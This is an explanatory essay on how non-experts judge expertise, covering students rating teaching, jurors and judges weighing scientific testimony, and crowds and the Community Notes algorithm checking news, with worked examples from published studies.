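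*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared active and passive teaching among 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the active class, students tried to solve each problem in small groups before the instructor gave them the full solution. In the passive class, the instructor presented the same solution straight away, as fluently as possible, while students filled in the answers on a handout. Both classes used the same slides and handouts. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups. One had the active class on static equilibrium and the passive class on fluids, and the other had the reverse.

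At the end of each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. A researcher who had not seen the teaching materials wrote the test from a list of learning objectives. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active classes than after the lectures, but they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also thought the teaching was better in the lectures.

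Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to effort. A fluent lecture makes the material seem easy, and listeners can mistake that ease for understanding. Students who only listened also had fewer chances to discover what they could not do. Students in the active classes had to struggle with problems before seeing the solution, and took the struggle as a sign that they were learning badly. In interviews, some complained that the classes felt "disjointed" and worried that their errors would go uncorrected, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*.

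The students took the test straight after the questionnaire, so they misjudged what they could do in that same class period rather than some distant result. However, the experiment compared two teaching methods, so it does not show how well students would rank lecturers who all used the same method.

The pattern also appears outside Harvard. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of surveyed students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. The paper suggests that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning, though the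 difference in content could also explain the result. Within the trial, students' earlier academic performance did not affect which sessions they preferred.

Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, advise teachers to tell students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning. That may help students accept a demanding course, but it does not give universities a way to correct the ratings. Students also struggle with confusing lectures, and a rating form cannot easily separate that struggle from the kind that comes with learning.

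### When to ask the students

In the last week of a calculus course, students can say whether the explanations were clear, how hard they had to work and whether they can do the exercises. They cannot yet know whether they will be able to use the calculus in an engineering course. An expert observer could not know this either, but experience with earlier students might help them predict it. Neither Carrell and West nor Braga and colleagues compared students' ratings with expert observers' ratings, so their results do not show whether experts would have done better.

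Braga and colleagues propose collecting ratings later, once students know how useful the material was. By then students would remember the teaching less well, and some might use the questionnaire to take revenge for a low grade. Another proposal is to record a few classes without telling the teacher which ones and have a professor from another university assess them. That would replace the students' judgement with an expert's, but the expert would still have to guess what the students will remember.

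## Jurors and judges weighing scientific testimony

Jurors usually meet a scientific expert for the first time in the witness box, whereas students spend a whole term with the teachers they rate. Jurors may also hear a second expert contradict the first. In lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, for example, experts disagreed in front of American juries about whether the product had caused the plaintiffs' cancer. Hans (2025) reports in *Juries Judging Science* that some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer, and that one judge thought there was credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate. Each side chooses and pays its own experts, so jurors cannot assume that either expert is neutral.

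Courts call experts because jurors and judges lack the experts' knowledge, but then ask those jurors and judges to decide which expert is right. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call this the fundamental paradox of expert evidence. Judges face it both when they decide a case without a jury and when they decide which experts a jury may hear.

### Five ways to choose between two experts

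In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust more. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or is not confident enough in those opinions to use them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

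Novices cannot check much of an expert's argument. Most jurors do not know whether a given dose of a chemical damages liver cells, or whether such damage in mice is good evidence about people. But they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman thinks a novice may reasonably take this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

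Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose expert X says that a chemical caused an illness in 80% of the cases where it did and in 20% of the cases where it did not. X's testimony then makes the odds that the chemical was the cause four times as high. If H is the claim that the chemical caused the illness, the general formula for this factor is

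P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false).

When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the odds rise by a further factor of

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

If Y is equally accurate and worked independently, this factor is also 4, and the two experts together make the odds 16 times as high. If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman shows that Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. This is the problem of shared error again, and a juror rarely knows enough about a scientific field to tell how serious it is.

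An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a review of published studies on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In court, though, both experts often have something to gain, since witnesses who help the side that hired them are more likely to be hired again.

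Track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a novice can sometimes check an answer that only an expert could have produced. Few people can work out when the next solar eclipse will pass over Santa Fe, but on the day anyone there can see whether the astronomer was right. An astronomer who is right repeatedly must know something that the novice does not. Jurors, however, cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right. In many cases nobody could know, because no later event reveals, for example, what caused a particular patient's cancer.

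That leaves jurors to judge experts mainly by their credentials and their performance in the witness box, and lawyers consider both when choosing whom to hire. Goldman's conclusion is mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, is more sceptical that novices can settle such disputes.

### When credentials take over

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested when jurors rely on credentials. They showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. Across four versions of the trial, the researchers varied the strength of the expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, credentials had little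 effect, and the mock jurors relied mainly on the content.

Only 13 or 14 people could have seen each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because people need surface cues such as credentials more when they cannot judge the testimony itself.

If better-qualified scientists are right more often, jurors who cannot follow the testimony will do better by trusting them than by guessing. But each side can search for a distinguished scientist who happens to support its case, which makes credentials a poorer guide in court than elsewhere. The result also gives the side with the more distinguished expert a reason to keep the testimony complicated.

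Jurors in real trials seem interested in the substance of expert testimony. Arizona allows jurors to submit questions to witnesses, and Hans describes a study of 50 civil trials there in which jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% of the questions were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. Video recordings of Arizona juries' deliberations also showed jurors trying to work out whether the experts were right. This does not quite contradict Cooper and colleagues, because lawyers normally go through an expert's credentials at the start of the testimony, so jurors have little need to ask about them. The questions also don't show how well the jurors understood the answers.

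### What jurors notice in a flawed study

Suppose a psychologist wants to show that leading questions make children report things that never happened. If every child in the study hears leading questions, there is no control group to show how many false reports children make without them. If the children who hear leading questions are younger than the others, age is a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. And if the person scoring the answers knows which children heard leading questions, the scorer's expectations may influence the scores, which is a form of experimenter bias.

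McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, tested whether jurors notice these three flaws. In the experiment, 223 people eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert described his own study of witness memory and suggestibility. The study had one of the flaws or none. Participants rated it lower than the sound version only when it had no control group.

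A missing control group may be the easiest of the three flaws to notice, because many people learn about control groups at school. In a national survey that Hans cites, 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. To notice a confound, a juror has to compare the groups and think of another explanation for the result. Even so, the missing control group had a limited effect, since it did not change readers' views of the child's credibility or the quality of the police interview.

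McAuliff and Duckworth also told some readers that the study had been published. When the study had no control group, being told this made readers rate the defendant as more likely to be guilty. The expert was testifying for the defence, so if readers had taken publication as a mark of quality, they should have rated guilt as less likely. The result is hard to explain and may be due to chance.

In another experiment, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, signs of good or bad research methods had no effect on judgements of guilt. The paper warns against concluding that research quality never matters to verdicts. The case summaries were short, participants did not deliberate, and the research always pointed towards innocence, so participants had no conflict to resolve.

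### Sixty juries and a DNA match

These experiments tested whether jurors could find flaws that nobody had pointed out. In *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007) instead tested how well jurors understood science that two experts had explained. They divided 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware into 60 juries of eight. Each jury watched a videotaped trial, based on a real case, about a masked man who had robbed a bank and thrown away his sweatshirt. The police found two hairs in the hood with mitochondrial DNA that matched the defendant's.

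Mitochondrial DNA lies outside the cell's nucleus, and people inherit it only from their mothers. Everyone in the same maternal line has the same sequence, so a match narrows down the suspects but cannot identify one person the way nuclear DNA practically can. Few of the jurors had heard of mitochondrial DNA before the trial.

Most of the jurors understood the basics. Before deliberating, 89% knew that nuclear DNA is better at proving identity. To test them further, the researchers had the defendant mention a half-brother with the same father but a different mother. Neither the experts nor the lawyers discussed him, but after deliberation 90% of the jurors correctly rejected the idea that the DNA could be his. On eight factual questions, the jurors averaged 5.6 correct answers before deliberation, but most of the questions were true or false, and guessing would get about half of those right.

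Jurors had more trouble when the two sides disagreed. Some people carry slightly different mitochondrial sequences in different cells (heteroplasmy), so the FBI does not exclude someone over a difference at a single position. The FBI's expert testified that 1 in 5,072 white men would match the hairs, but he had counted only exact matches. The defence expert pointed out that men who differed at one position could not be excluded either, so the number of possible sources was higher. The prosecutor replied that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because the defendant did not have it. That was wrong, because the question was how many other men the test could not exclude.

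About two thirds of the jurors answered this question correctly on a questionnaire after deliberation. But in the transcripts, jurors on several juries repeated the prosecutor's argument. One juror concluded that since the defendant did not have heteroplasmy, there was a 99.98% chance that the hair was his.

This juror had made a second mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy. The 99.98% is the proportion of white men who would not match, but the probability that the hair is the defendant's also depends on the other evidence. Suppose 50,000 other white men lived close enough to have robbed the bank. About ten of them would match too, so with no other evidence, the probability that the hair was the defendant's would be about 1 in 11, or 9%. The opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, is to ignore the match because ten other men share it. If the other evidence had put the probability at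 1%, the match would raise it to 98%.

How an expert presents such numbers also matters. Hans reports that people find a probability of 0.001 more impressive than a chance of 1 in 1,000, though the two are equal. Such differences more easily mislead people who are less comfortable with numbers.

In earlier experiments that Hans and colleagues review, people generally gave DNA matches less weight than probability theory prescribes. Some of that caution may have been reasonable. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 tests, the risk of a false match is at least 1 in 1,000, even if only one person in a billion has the same DNA. One of these experiments found that people did worry about laboratory errors, so a juror who seems bad at statistics may have considered a risk that the researchers' calculation left out.

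Jurors with more education, especially those who had taken more mathematics and science courses, understood the DNA evidence better, while those with more reservations about science understood it less well. Jurors who wrote at least two correct statements when asked to define mitochondrial DNA put the probability that the defendant was the robber at 74% on average, compared with 55% for those who wrote none. The first group may have appreciated the strength of the match, but better-educated jurors may also be more willing to believe the prosecution in general.

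Deliberation raised the average score only from 5.6 to 5.8, improving understanding much less than the jurors' prior education had. All the jurors deliberated, so even this small gain could have come from answering the same questions twice. Hans adds that jurors with less formal education gained the most.

The researchers also gave some juries aids. A notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary improved understanding, and so did a checklist that guided jurors through the decision. Taking notes and asking questions did not help, although they often do in other studies. The trial lasted only an hour and had two experts, so jurors may have had little need to take notes.

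### Judges are not much better

American judges are supposed to keep unsound science away from juries. In an experiment in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), judges read about an expert's research and decided whether they would admit it as evidence. Only 17% would admit it, and the judges were no more likely to do so when the research was sound or when a peer-reviewed journal had published it.

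Judges with scientific training rated sound research higher, and a study with a confound lower, than other judges did. Training made no difference to ratings when the study had no control group or was open to experimenter bias.

In a later experiment, the testimony concerned a psychologist's test of a student's intelligence, and the researchers varied whether the test was reliable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, judges were likely to allow the testimony either way. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports that lawyers and mock jurors were also largely insensitive to differences in scientific quality. Judges excluded most of the evidence in the earlier experiment and were willing to admit it in this one, but their decisions did not depend on the quality of the science in either experiment.

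A judge has much higher status than a juror, but that status comes from knowing the law. Hans cites a study that found only about 7% of federal judges had majored in science or technology. On toxicology, the expertise gap may be almost as wide for the judge as for the jury. Experience on the bench does not necessarily narrow the gap, because judges seldom learn whether an expert they believed was right.

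Judges' own opinions can also affect how they assess research. In one study that Hans describes, law students and state judges read research on the death penalty, including whether it deters crime. They rated the research more highly when its results agreed with their own views. Ordinary people do the same, and scientific knowledge does not always prevent it. In a study of attitudes to climate change, people who knew more about science were more biased in evaluating the evidence.

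### Verdicts in real trials

Few real trials have a known right answer, so researchers have mostly compared juries with judges. They asked judges who presided over jury trials to record the verdict they would have given. In the best-known of these studies (Kalven and Zeisel, 1966), judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases, both criminal and civil. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If judges and juries each convicted 75% of defendants at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time.

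Several studies also found that judges and juries disagreed about as often in complex trials as in simple ones. Hans argues that if jurors' confusion were producing wrong verdicts, judges and juries should disagree more when the evidence is harder to understand. This argument is strong only if judges understand complex evidence well, because judges and juries who are both confused may make the same mistakes and still agree. Hans accepts that judges may have no more scientific expertise than juries, but considers them the right comparison because a judge would decide the case if a jury did not.

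Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, examined 13 complex jury trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, and rated only two of the verdicts as hard to defend. In a trade secrets case, for example, the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, but nearly all of them favoured a sensible verdict, because a fair decision did not depend on understanding the chemistry as a scientist would. Jurors can decide a case without grading the science itself. However, Lempert's findings rest on his own ratings of unusually well-documented trials, and a defensible verdict can still be wrong.

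When juries made mistakes, Lempert often attributed them to someone other than the jurors. In a trial about asbestosis, a lung disease, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the disease gets worse over time. The defence called no witness to explain that the disease's course varies from patient to patient. The jurors therefore awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected.

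### Whether opposing experts help

The asbestos jury might have done better if a second expert had corrected the first. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) tested how much competition between experts helps, using math problems, which have right answers. Participants had a minute per problem to choose between two answers. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for a blank.

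Before they answered, two other participants gave them advice. The researchers had shown both advisers the correct answer and allowed them to lie. One adviser earned money for every participant who got the problem right, and the other for every participant who got it wrong. The participants knew this but did not know which adviser was which.

In some versions, the advisers also exchanged reasons and could answer each other. In others, they paid a penalty for lying, or the experimenter replaced any false statement with the correct answer before reading it out. The table shows average earnings per problem, in cents. The stronger participants had scored at least 680 on the math section of the SAT, an American college admission test, and the weaker ones between 450 and 660. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half of the people without advisers got it right.

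| Advice | Weaker participants | Stronger participants | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposed advisers | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| The same, exchanging reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| The same, with a $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| The same, with a $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| The same, with every statement checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

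Someone who answers every problem earns an average of 7 cents if 57% of the answers are right, and 35 cents if 85% are. Hearing two advisers contradict each other therefore did not help the weaker participants, who earned slightly less than people working alone. They did much better when the advisers had to give reasons, and better still when lying was expensive.

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that exchanging reasons closes the gap between weaker and stronger participants, but the evidence for this is thin. When advisers had to pay a dollar for each reason they gave, the gap was 11 cents, compared with 12 cents without reasons. Only the 12-cent gap was statistically significant, but a one-cent difference hardly shows that the gap had closed.

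The results for hard problems matter more for the courtroom. Exchanging reasons raised participants' earnings on easy problems from 25 to 45 cents but left them at about 12 cents on hard ones. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most participants could not follow the reasons on hard problems, or that the advisers merely accused each other of lying. Argument helped only where people could almost have found the answer themselves, which also matters for debate between AI systems. Penalties worked on hard problems too, because participants could see that an adviser had no motive to lie even if they did not understand the answer.

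But the advisers all knew the right answer, so every false statement was a lie. Two scientists testifying in a trial may both be sincere, and a penalty for lying does not correct an honest mistake. The individual estimates are also noisy. On hard problems, participants lost 9 cents when the experimenter checked the statements only half of the time, but gained 43 cents when the same arrangement included a $1 penalty.

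Experiments with mock trials have produced mixed results. Hans describes one by Levett and Kovera in which members of the public read a case summary containing either good or poor research from a defence expert, and some also heard from an opposing expert. Participants noticed the difference in quality. Those who heard the opposing expert were no better at noticing it, but they were more sceptical of the testimony in general, even when the research was good.

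Other experiments found that an opposing expert can strongly influence jurors. In Mitchell and Garrett (2021), a defence expert neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying either that the crime-scene prints were too poor to judge or that they excluded the defendant. An expert who discussed methods and error rates was less effective. In a later study of firearms evidence, however, testimony about the limits of the research reduced the effect of the prosecution's expert. Rebuttal can make verdicts more accurate if the original evidence is unsound, but it misleads jurors if it persuades them to discount a correct fingerprint match.

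The evidence on cross-examination is just as mixed. In an experiment with university students, it did not make them more sensitive to problems with an expert's research. But Austin and Kovera (2015), in *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence*, found that it can teach jurors about missing control groups, the flaw they are most likely to notice without help. To expose a subtler flaw, a lawyer has to recognise it first, and lawyers did no better than judges and jurors in the experiment with the intelligence test.

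### Better trials or better-trained jurors

Some of the remedies Hans recommends would barely change who decides. Judges could schedule opposing experts back to back, so that jurors do not have to compare testimony from different weeks. Experts could present statistics in tables that make the prosecutor's fallacy harder to commit. Courts could also write clearer verdict forms. In one of Lempert's cases, about polluted groundwater, the jury asked what a question on the form meant and received a confusing answer. Its replies were inconsistent, and the court had to overturn the verdict. The notebooks and checklists in the DNA experiment are also inexpensive, and some evidence supports their use.

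A more radical proposal is to choose jurors for their education or specialist knowledge, or to replace ordinary judges with expert ones. The DNA experiment provides some support for this, because jurors' education and science courses predicted their understanding much better than the opportunity to deliberate did. Hans and colleagues themselves suggest that a jury of graduates or specialists might be more accurate in some complex cases. Specialists would also rely less on a witness's credentials, since they could follow more of the testimony.

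Hans nevertheless advises against special juries. Educated people can be particularly good at interpreting evidence to suit the conclusion they prefer. A single expert may also dominate the discussion, and the other jurors cannot easily tell whether that person is right. More varied juries tend to deliberate better, and they represent the community, which matters when jurors must also decide whether a company behaved responsibly. The Arizona recordings suggest that ordinary juries already make some use of expertise, because jurors who understood the evidence better helped the others and had the most influence. But this works only if at least one juror understands the evidence and the others recognise who that is. When students in the biology course graded in groups, including one strong student in each group made little difference.

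Specialist judges would avoid some of these problems, but only if they specialized in the right subject. The Roundup trials involved rodent experiments, studies of disease in people who had used the product, and statistical analyses that pooled earlier research. A chemist would be a novice in most of these areas. General scientific training may not be enough, since in the admissibility experiment it helped judges with only one of the three flaws.

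Tutorials are a compromise between the two approaches. Judges in patent cases already receive them, usually from the parties, before hearing the experts. A few studies suggest that short training can help people understand statistics and scientific evidence about causes. The Federal Judicial Center, the American federal courts' research and education agency, made a video to explain the patent process to jurors, and a small study found that it greatly increased their knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that the video presented the patent office's point of view and might bias jurors. As far as Hans knows, courts do not routinely use it.

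## Crowds checking the news

People who come across a news story on social media usually don't hear experts argue over it, as jurors do. Social media companies have relied on professional fact-checkers to identify false stories, but there are only a few hundred fact-checking organisations in the world, and Facebook alone has about 2 billion daily users. Many people also consider fact-checkers biased, including half of Americans and 70% of Republicans in one survey. Researchers have therefore tested whether groups of ordinary people could do some of the fact-checking.

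### Rating articles from the headline

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged, for example because they seemed likely to be misleading or were spreading widely. Three professional fact-checkers read each article and researched its main claim online. In addition, 1,128 American laypeople from Amazon Mechanical Turk each rated 20 articles. They spent about 36 seconds on each article and saw only the headline and first sentence, though half of them also saw the publisher's web domain. Both groups answered the same seven questions, such as how accurate and how unbiased the article was, and the researchers averaged the answers into one rating.

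The three fact-checkers often disagreed. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, and only 0.56 for political articles. When they labeled each article true, misleading, false or "not sure", all three chose the same label for 49% of the articles and three different labels for 9%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because four experienced journalists who later rated the same articles agreed only slightly more, with a correlation of 0.67.

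To find out how many laypeople it would take to match this, Allen and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and correlated each group's average ratings with those of the three fact-checkers. When laypeople knew the publisher, a group of eight reached a correlation of 0.58, not significantly below 0.62, and a group of 22 reached 0.66, significantly above it. Without the publisher's name, it took 12 people to reach 0.57.

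This comparison favours the crowd, because the researchers compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average contains less noise than a single rating, so it is easier to predict. If the three fact-checkers' ratings were about equally spread out, the crowd's correlation with a single fact-checker is its correlation with the average multiplied by

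√((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3), or about 0.86.

The 22 laypeople would therefore correlate with one fact-checker at about 0.57, slightly less than another fact-checker would. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) cites figures from the appendix of Allen and colleagues' study that show the same thing. Coming this close to a fact-checker is still impressive for people who had read little more than a headline.

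Allen and colleagues also used the ratings of 26 laypeople to sort articles into true and not true. The crowd's label matched the fact-checkers' majority label for 83% of the articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and for 74% of the others. Individual laypeople often misjudged articles even when the crowd did well. Ten ratings of an article cost about 90 cents.

### Fresh stories from unreliable websites

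*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Each day the researchers took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one with no clear slant. About 90 ordinary Americans and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each of the 135 articles within 72 hours of publication. The fact-checkers' most common verdict was treated as the right answer.

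Two of the researchers summarise the results in *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021). The crowd's most common verdict was right for less than 63% of the articles, while a single fact-checker agreed with the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. The best machine learning methods for predicting the fact-checkers' verdict from the crowd's answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a single fact-checker on the same articles.

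### Why the two studies disagree

Sanderson and Tucker suggest that their articles were harder to judge. Allen and colleagues included stories from mainstream publishers, which laypeople may find easier. Resnick and colleagues could check this because they had 54 laypeople and four journalists rate articles from both studies. The laypeople did about equally well on both sets. On the articles from fringe sites, they agreed less with the journalists, but the journalists also agreed less with each other. Even on those articles, 19 laypeople predicted a journalist's ratings better than three other journalists did. Article selection is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

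Timing may matter more. In the first three days after publication, a layperson may have no fact-check or rival report to find or remember. The articles in Allen and colleagues' study were often months or years old. Resnick and colleagues could not test this explanation because their participants also rated the articles weeks or months after publication.

The studies also used different scoring rules. General leniency doesn't lower a crowd's correlation with fact-checkers, but it does lead the crowd to call many false articles true. When Allen and colleagues turned ratings into verdicts, they corrected for leniency by setting the cut-off using fact-checkers' labels for other articles. Godel and colleagues' simplest method used the crowd's verdicts uncorrected. Their machine learning methods could learn a similar correction, and the best ones came within 1.5 percentage points of a fact-checker.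 So the crowd may have had more useful information than its raw verdicts suggested.

Both studies used other fact-checkers' opinions as the standard, but they constructed it differently. Godel and colleagues had to leave out the fact-checker they were scoring, so they compared that person with a smaller panel than the one they used for the crowd. A smaller panel usually gives a noisier verdict, which would make the single fact-checker look worse than in a fair comparison. However, they counted tied votes as "not misinformation", which could have had the opposite effect. Chance could also have affected the results, since Resnick and colleagues calculate that an accuracy of 65% on 135 articles has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

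Martel and co-authors' review of the wider research, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, reports that crowd ratings correlate strongly with fact-checkers' ratings across a variety of designs, articles and participants. This is compatible with Godel and colleagues' results, which concern verdicts on individual articles.

### Does searching for evidence help?

Fact-checkers tend to leave an article quickly and look up what other sources say about it, while students and even history professors tend to stay on the page and look for signs of quality. Resnick and colleagues tested whether laypeople judge articles better if they have to look elsewhere. One group only read the articles. Another had to search for evidence and paste in a link to the best they found. A third group saw up to four links that the second group had chosen, including the most popular ones among liberals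 and among conservatives.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers scored laypeople and journalists by how well they predicted the ratings of one journalist who was not on the panel.

| | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Saw links found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one layperson with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Laypeople needed to equal one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
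| Laypeople needed to equal two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Laypeople needed to equal three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |
| Correlation between liberals and conservatives | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

People who saw the shared links agreed with each other more than people who searched for themselves, but large groups of them predicted the journalists' judgments less well. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who read the same few links made the same mistakes.

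The group that searched may also have done better partly because less diligent people dropped out of it before the task began. Only 28% of the people assigned to search completed the entry test, compared with 41% of those assigned only to read, probably because the search instructions were longer.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments. In the first, Americans judged articles within two days of publication. Encouraging them to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false or misleading article, an increase of 19%. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false article called it true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it called it false. The effect was about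 as large three to six months after publication, so waiting for better coverage did not reduce it much.

In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded what people searched for and what Google returned. The increase in belief occurred mainly among people whose results included unreliable sites. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned no unreliable sites, but 63% of searches for "engineered famine" did. An author can therefore influence what a sceptical reader finds by inventing a phrase.

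Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In the two experiments that compared separate groups, belief in true articles rose by 7 and 15 percentage points, somewhat more than belief in false ones. People became more trusting in general, which would barely affect a correlation like the one Resnick and colleagues used. But when the same people judged an article before and after searching, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones, so general trust cannot explain the whole effect. Resnick and colleagues also required participants to choose a piece of evidence, and averaged the participants' ratings.

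Searching sometimes makes people more sceptical. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, people who had watched misleading videos found them less credible after searching online. Searching probably helps more when good sources have covered the claim and people use search terms that find them.

### Political balance as a cure for shared error

Averaging the ratings of a politically balanced crowd can remove an error that members of one party share, provided the other party makes the opposite error. Suppose an article deserves an accuracy rating of 3 out of 7, but both parties overrate it by one point, perhaps because it is well written. Party loyalty also lowers the Democrats' average by one point, to 3, and raises the Republicans' by one point, to 5. A balanced crowd gives the article 4, because the partisan errors cancel out but the shared one-point error remains.

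Partisanship seems to have a fairly small effect on ratings of news articles like these. After participants in Resnick and colleagues' study had searched for evidence, the average ratings of 18 liberals and 18 conservatives correlated at 0.88, only slightly lower than the 0.94 correlation between two random groups of 18.

Balancing crowds politically did not clearly improve their agreement with experts either. In Allen and colleagues' study, individual Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but crowds of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than balanced crowds of the same size. In Resnick and colleagues' study, about 7 liberals who had searched for evidence were as good as three journalists, while it took about 15 people from the mixed group. The liberals may have been better judges of these articles, or the journalists may have shared the liberals' political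 bias, in which case the standard itself leans to one side and hides the benefit of balance. Resnick and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. A balanced crowd does make it harder for either party to dismiss the result as the other party's opinion.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

In 2021, Twitter (now X) began testing Birdwatch, which it later renamed Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Every user sees a note under the post if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

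The first version of Birdwatch displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". This allowed a large group of like-minded people to get a note through on their own. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

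Here μ is the overall mean, which is higher if people tend to rate notes as helpful. The rater term i(u) is high for lenient raters. The numbers f(u) and f(n) represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note term i(n) is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for lenient and like-minded raters. X displays the note if i(n) is high enough, and in 2022 the threshold was 0.40.

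The program uses only the ratings, with no labels for who is on the left or the right. It finds the values of all these terms that best predict the ratings. People who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints.

Suppose a blue camp has 90 raters, each with a viewpoint of +1, and a green camp has 10, each with a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.4 and all the rater terms are zero. Every blue rater finds note A helpful and no green rater does. Nine out of ten raters in each camp find note B helpful. Both notes therefore have 90 helpful ratings out of 100, and the old rule would have displayed both.

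For note A, the prediction should be 1 for the blue camp and 0 for the green camp:

0.4 + i(A) + f(A) = 1 and 0.4 + i(A) − f(A) = 0.

The solution is i(A) = 0.1 and f(A) = 0.5. For note B, the prediction should be 0.9 for both camps, so i(B) = 0.5 and f(B) = 0.

| Note | Blue raters who found it helpful | Green raters who found it helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note term | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
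| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| B | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The model attributes note A's success to its viewpoint and note B's to the note itself.

If only blue raters have seen note A, the program has just one equation, i(A) + f(A) = 0.6, which has many solutions. To choose between them, it adds a penalty of 0.15 times the square of the note term and 0.03 times the square of the note's viewpoint. Attributing all the enthusiasm to the note term would give a penalty of 0.15 × 0.6², or 0.054. The smallest penalty, 0.009, comes from a note term of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5. The program therefore treats praise from one camp as partisan until the other camp agrees.

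After the first calculation, the program removes raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time and people who have written too many unhelpful notes. It then repeats the calculation with the remaining raters. In 2022, the filter removed about half of the raters. It excludes careless and malicious raters, but it could also exclude well-informed people who often disagree with the consensus.

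### What agreement between the camps measures

The note term measures agreement across a political divide. It reflects whether the note is true only to the extent that people on both sides can tell. If most people on both sides believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, a note repeating that myth could pass. A correct note will fail if one side rejects it. The method therefore has the same limit as a politically balanced crowd, because it discounts errors that one side makes but not errors that both make.

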